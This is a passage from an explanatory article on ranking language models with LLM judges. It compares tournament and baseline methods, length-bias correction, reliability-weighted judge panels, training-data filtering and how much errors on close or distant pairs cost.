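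The size of a misfit matters more than its statistical significance, because with enough comparisons even a trivial misfit is significant. The predicted win rate of GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus in the earlier example is off by 4 points, which doesn't change the order of the three systems. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 systems' average win rates when they judged each pair in both orders, with two calls per order. When they kept only one call per question, in a random order, a cycle appeared among Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus. Cycles on single questions therefore mostly disappear in the averages. Removing them explicitly seems to add little, since choosing the ranking that reverses the fewest verdicts did not improve agreement with people in the earlier test on news summaries.

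### What the tournament improved

Xu and colleagues compared their rankings with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two anonymous models. The table gives the results with and without a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. Spearman's correlation compares the systems' ranks, and the last column is calculated from Kendall's correlation.

| Method | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the opposite order, out of 190 |
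|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Tournament | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| Fixed baseline, corrected for length | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Tournament, corrected for length | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

With the length correction, the tournament raised Spearman's correlation from 95.0 to 96.4 percent and Kendall's from 82.1 to 86.3 percent, a net gain of four concordant pairs. Some of this gain may come from the tournament using ten times as many comparisons as the fixed baseline, rather than from handling intransitivity better. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of judgments.

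Correcting for length put 17 or 18 more pairs in the right order, about four times the tournament's gain. A preference for long answers can be transitive, so no tournament would remove it. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of length correction because the human ranking was a version of the Arena leaderboard that already adjusts for style. The judge and the systems also date from 2024 or earlier.

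A full tournament of 190 pairings takes about 612,000 calls, with 805 questions and four calls for each pair of answers. Xu and colleagues propose a scheme that needs fewer calls, modelled on Swiss-system chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents of similar strength. The scheme adds systems one at a time, first comparing each new system with a randomly chosen ranked system on all the questions to give it a provisional score. It then compares the new system with whichever remaining system has the closest score, and updates the scores after each pairing.

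The number of pairings for each new system is the base-2 logarithm of the number already ranked, rounded up, so the hundredth system needs 7 pairings instead of 99. Ranking 20 systems from scratch takes 65 pairings with the published algorithm, about a third as many as a full tournament. The resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from the full tournament, and better than those from the fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues did not test the scheme with fewer pairings together with the length correction.

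### Weighting several judges

Averaging several judges can cancel their separate errors, but an equal average gives the worst judge as much influence as the best. *Who can we trust?* (2026) proposes a version of the Bradley–Terry model, called BT-σ, that estimates each judge's reliability from the comparisons alone. The chance that judge k prefers item i to item j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score i − score j) / σₖ))

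All judges share the same item scores, but each has its own σ. If two items differ by one unit, a judge with a σ of 0.5 prefers the better one 88 percent of the time, and a judge with a σ of 2 does so 62 percent of the time. The method estimates the scores and the σ values together, without human labels. When every judge compares every pair, the items are ranked by total wins, with each judge's verdicts weighted by 1/σ.

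The test used eight open models as judges, each with 3 to 9 billion parameters and released in 2023 or 2024. On SummEval, the average rank correlation with human scores was 49.4 percent with equal weights and 50.5 percent with BT-σ. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 50.4 percent. For coherence, where the weights helped most, BT-σ raised the correlation from 53.9 to 57.4 percent, but Gemma alone reached 61.2 percent. BT-σ's weights are therefore useful mainly when the best judge is unknown.

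The comparison with plain averaging, which scored 45.2 percent, looks more impressive than it should. In a complete set of comparisons, averaging the probabilities always gives the same order as an equally weighted Bradley–Terry fit to the same probabilities. But *Who can we trust?* describes a correction for position bias only for the Bradley–Terry methods, which probably explains the gap between 45.2 and 49.4 percent.

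The weights also measure consistency more than accuracy. On SummEval, 1/σ correlated at 0.90 with a judge's freedom from cycles and at 0.72 with its agreement with people. If most of the judges share a preference for long answers, they will look consistent and keep their influence. A cautious judge whose probabilities all lie between 0.45 and 0.55 will get a low weight, even if it always favors the better answer. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) also models differences between judges, using a panel of 20 that includes strong and weak ones. A larger panel doesn't fix shared bias, which the evaluator can detect only with outside evidence such as human labels.

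### Filtering the training data

Developers who train their own judge can try to remove inconsistent verdicts from its training data. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 systems in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order. They looked for intransitive groups of answers, in which a chain of wins or ties leads from any answer to any other even though at least one pair has a clear winner. Within each group, they ranked the answers by their wins and ties and discarded the verdicts that conflicted with this ranking. This left about 80 percent of the data.

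When Qwen2.5-7B was tested on answers from seven other systems, the share of answers in intransitive groups was 64.28 percent after training on the full data and 50.50 percent after training on the filtered data. Discarding a random 20 percent of the data had little effect, so the gain came from the choice of which verdicts to remove.

These percentages are much higher than rates per triad would be. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers correctly except that each ties with its immediate neighbours. Only 5 of the 35 triads violate transitivity, but the ties connect all seven answers into one group, so the share is 100 percent. A judge with an ordinary threshold can therefore do very badly on this measure.

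Average agreement with people rose only slightly, from 66.5 to 67.1 percent, and the rank correlation with human preferences rose from 0.96 to 0.97. Agreement improved for four of the five training sets and stayed the same for the other, which suggests a small real gain. But the filtered model was still slightly less accurate than Qwen2.5-Max, the source of the training verdicts, which agreed with people 68.9 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-Max was also less consistent than the filtered model, with 67.96 percent of the answers it judged in intransitive groups.

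### Why errors on close pairs may cost little

Brocai and Becker argue that evaluators worry too much about inconsistency on close pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by the gap between the items' latent scores. The better item wins 55 percent of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 98 percent of the time when it is 4. A verdict for the worse item is therefore much stronger evidence that something is wrong with the judge when the gap is large.

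That shows how surprising an error is, not how much it damages the ranking. In a complete tournament, every reversed verdict moves one win from one item to the other, however large the gap between them. The damage depends on whether the errors cancel out. Suppose seven items have the true order A to G, and a judge gets 6 of the 21 pairs wrong. The table shows each item's wins when the errors fall on the six pairs of neighbours and when they fall on the six pairs furthest apart.

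| Item | No errors | Neighbours reversed | Most distant pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 3 |

When the neighbours are reversed, C wrongly beats B and wrongly loses to D, so its number of wins stays the same. The only ties are between the top two items and between the bottom two. When the distant pairs are reversed, the best items only lose wins and the worst only gain them, which leaves all seven tied. Both judges are right on 71 percent of pairs, so overall agreement with people would not distinguish them. Kendall's count of cycles would distinguish them, because the errors on neighbours create 5 cycles and the errors on distant pairs create 14, the maximum for seven items.

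Errors cancel only if each item meets opponents both above and below it in the ranking. In a knockout, or a sort that compares neighbours, one wrong verdict on a close pair can decide the order. The Swiss-style scheme saves comparisons by pairing close opponents, which also removes some of this protection.

In Brocai and Becker's simulation, random errors on distant pairs also damaged the ranking more than errors on close ones. The items' latent scores followed a normal distribution, and the human verdicts came from the Bradley–Terry model. The effect was weaker for judges that guessed on close pairs instead of disagreeing. It also shrank as overall agreement rose, because every judge's ranking was then nearly perfect, so the argument matters most for weak judges.

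### Which measures predicted a good ranking

Both sets of texts in the study have a human ranking to test against. Teachers compared the school texts in pairs and picked the one that was easier for students to understand. Human graders rated the student essays from 1 to 6. The six judges were GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, two Ministral 3 models with 3 and 14 billion parameters, and two Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion. Most of the models' transitivity violations were intransitive ties, and none were strict cycles.

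Overall consistency was a poor predictor of ranking quality. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict when the two texts were swapped on 78 percent of pairs and GPT-5.4-mini on 80 percent, but mini's ranking was much closer to the teachers', with a correlation of 0.83. Gemma-3-4B ranked the texts about as well as nano but kept its verdict on only 22 percent of pairs.

The next table shows the two correlations given earlier, for all pairs and for the most distant pairs, alongside those for three other measures. The p-values are corrected for testing five measures.

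| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency after a swap, all pairs | 0.56 | 0.198 |
| Consistency, closest quarter of pairs | 0.25 | 0.892 |
| Consistency, most distant quarter of pairs | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Preference for the first text when the verdict changed | 0.13 | 0.892 |
| Rate of intransitive triads | −0.61 | 0.174 |

Only consistency on distant pairs predicted accuracy significantly, but intransitivity may still be informative. Its correlation with accuracy, −0.61, is fairly strong, and the p-value before the correction would be about 0.04. With 12 data points, only a very strong relationship can pass the corrected test, and the points aren't fully independent because each judge appears twice. Intransitivity also correlated closely with inconsistency after a swap (0.93), so the two measures largely reflect the same indecision.

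The judges were small models, and all the texts came from education. Brocai and Becker chose those texts because each has a human score, which answers on chatbot leaderboards usually lack. The essay scores are coarse, with 28 percent of pairs tied, but excluding ties did not change the correlation for distant pairs. The finding has not been tested with today's strongest judges or on answers to open questions.

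An evaluator without human scores can create pairs that are far apart in quality by planting serious errors in copies of good answers. A judge that can't reliably prefer the original, whichever answer comes first, is unsuitable for ranking even if its judgments contain few cycles.

### When close pairs decide the outcome

Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more on leaderboards of similar systems. If the top five systems are nearly equal, readers want to know about the pairs on which the judge is least reliable, and large differences further down the ranking don't help. Better averaging also has limits. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many verdicts are needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting that one system is better. If the better system wins 55 percent of the informative comparisons, the test needs 617 such comparisons. Many prompts don't separate the two systems,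 so the test needs 1,012 prompts with the most informative baseline and 1,372 with o3 as the baseline, while Arena-Hard-v2.0 has 750. If the better system wins 60 percent, 251 to 341 prompts are enough.

Cut-offs cause a similar problem. When a program funds the best 20 of 60 proposals, the 20th and 21st may be almost equally good, but only the 20th gets funded. A high rank correlation over all 60 is weak evidence that this choice is reliable. If the judge settles close pairs by length, longer proposals will have an advantage at the boundary every time.

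When a judge picks one answer for one user, there are no other comparisons to cancel an error. The harm from an error depends on the real difference in quality between the answers, which may be large even when the judge rates them as tied. For example, a judge may rate two medical answers equally because it missed a dangerous dose in one of them. Someone who accepts Brocai and Becker's argument could reply that choosing the slightly worse of two close answers does the user little harm, but this assumes that the judge's latent scores reflect what matters to the user.

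### Choosing a procedure by use

The check with planted errors should come first, because no method of aggregation can rescue a judge that fails it. After that, the procedure depends on the use:

| Use | Procedure | When to rely on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking items of widely different quality | Compare all pairs in both orders and fit Bradley–Terry scores. | The misfits are small, and a sample of human rankings agrees. Intransitive ties are no reason to reject the ranking. |
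| Checking whether a new version beats the old one | Compare the two directly on as many questions as possible. | The lead is clearly larger than its sampling error. |
| Ranking closely matched systems | Compare all pairs, correct for length, and repeat with a judge from another developer. | The order stays the same with the other judge and when the evaluator resamples the questions. |
| Selecting items above a cut-off | Rank everything once, then spend extra calls on items near the boundary. | The item is clearly above or below the cut-off. A person decides the rest. |
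| Choosing one answer for a user | Ask in both orders and check serious errors separately. | Both orders agree. If they don't, use a rule fixed in advance, or a person if an error could do harm. |
| Producing training data | Remove or down-weight pairs whose verdict reverses. | The trained model agrees better with people, as well as with itself. |

If the order of closely matched systems isn't stable, giving each system a range of possible ranks is better than sorting them into tiers, because tiers can't represent intransitive ties. For example, if B can't be separated from A or from C, but A is clearly better than C, the ranges could be 1–2 for A, 1–3 for B and 2–3 for C.
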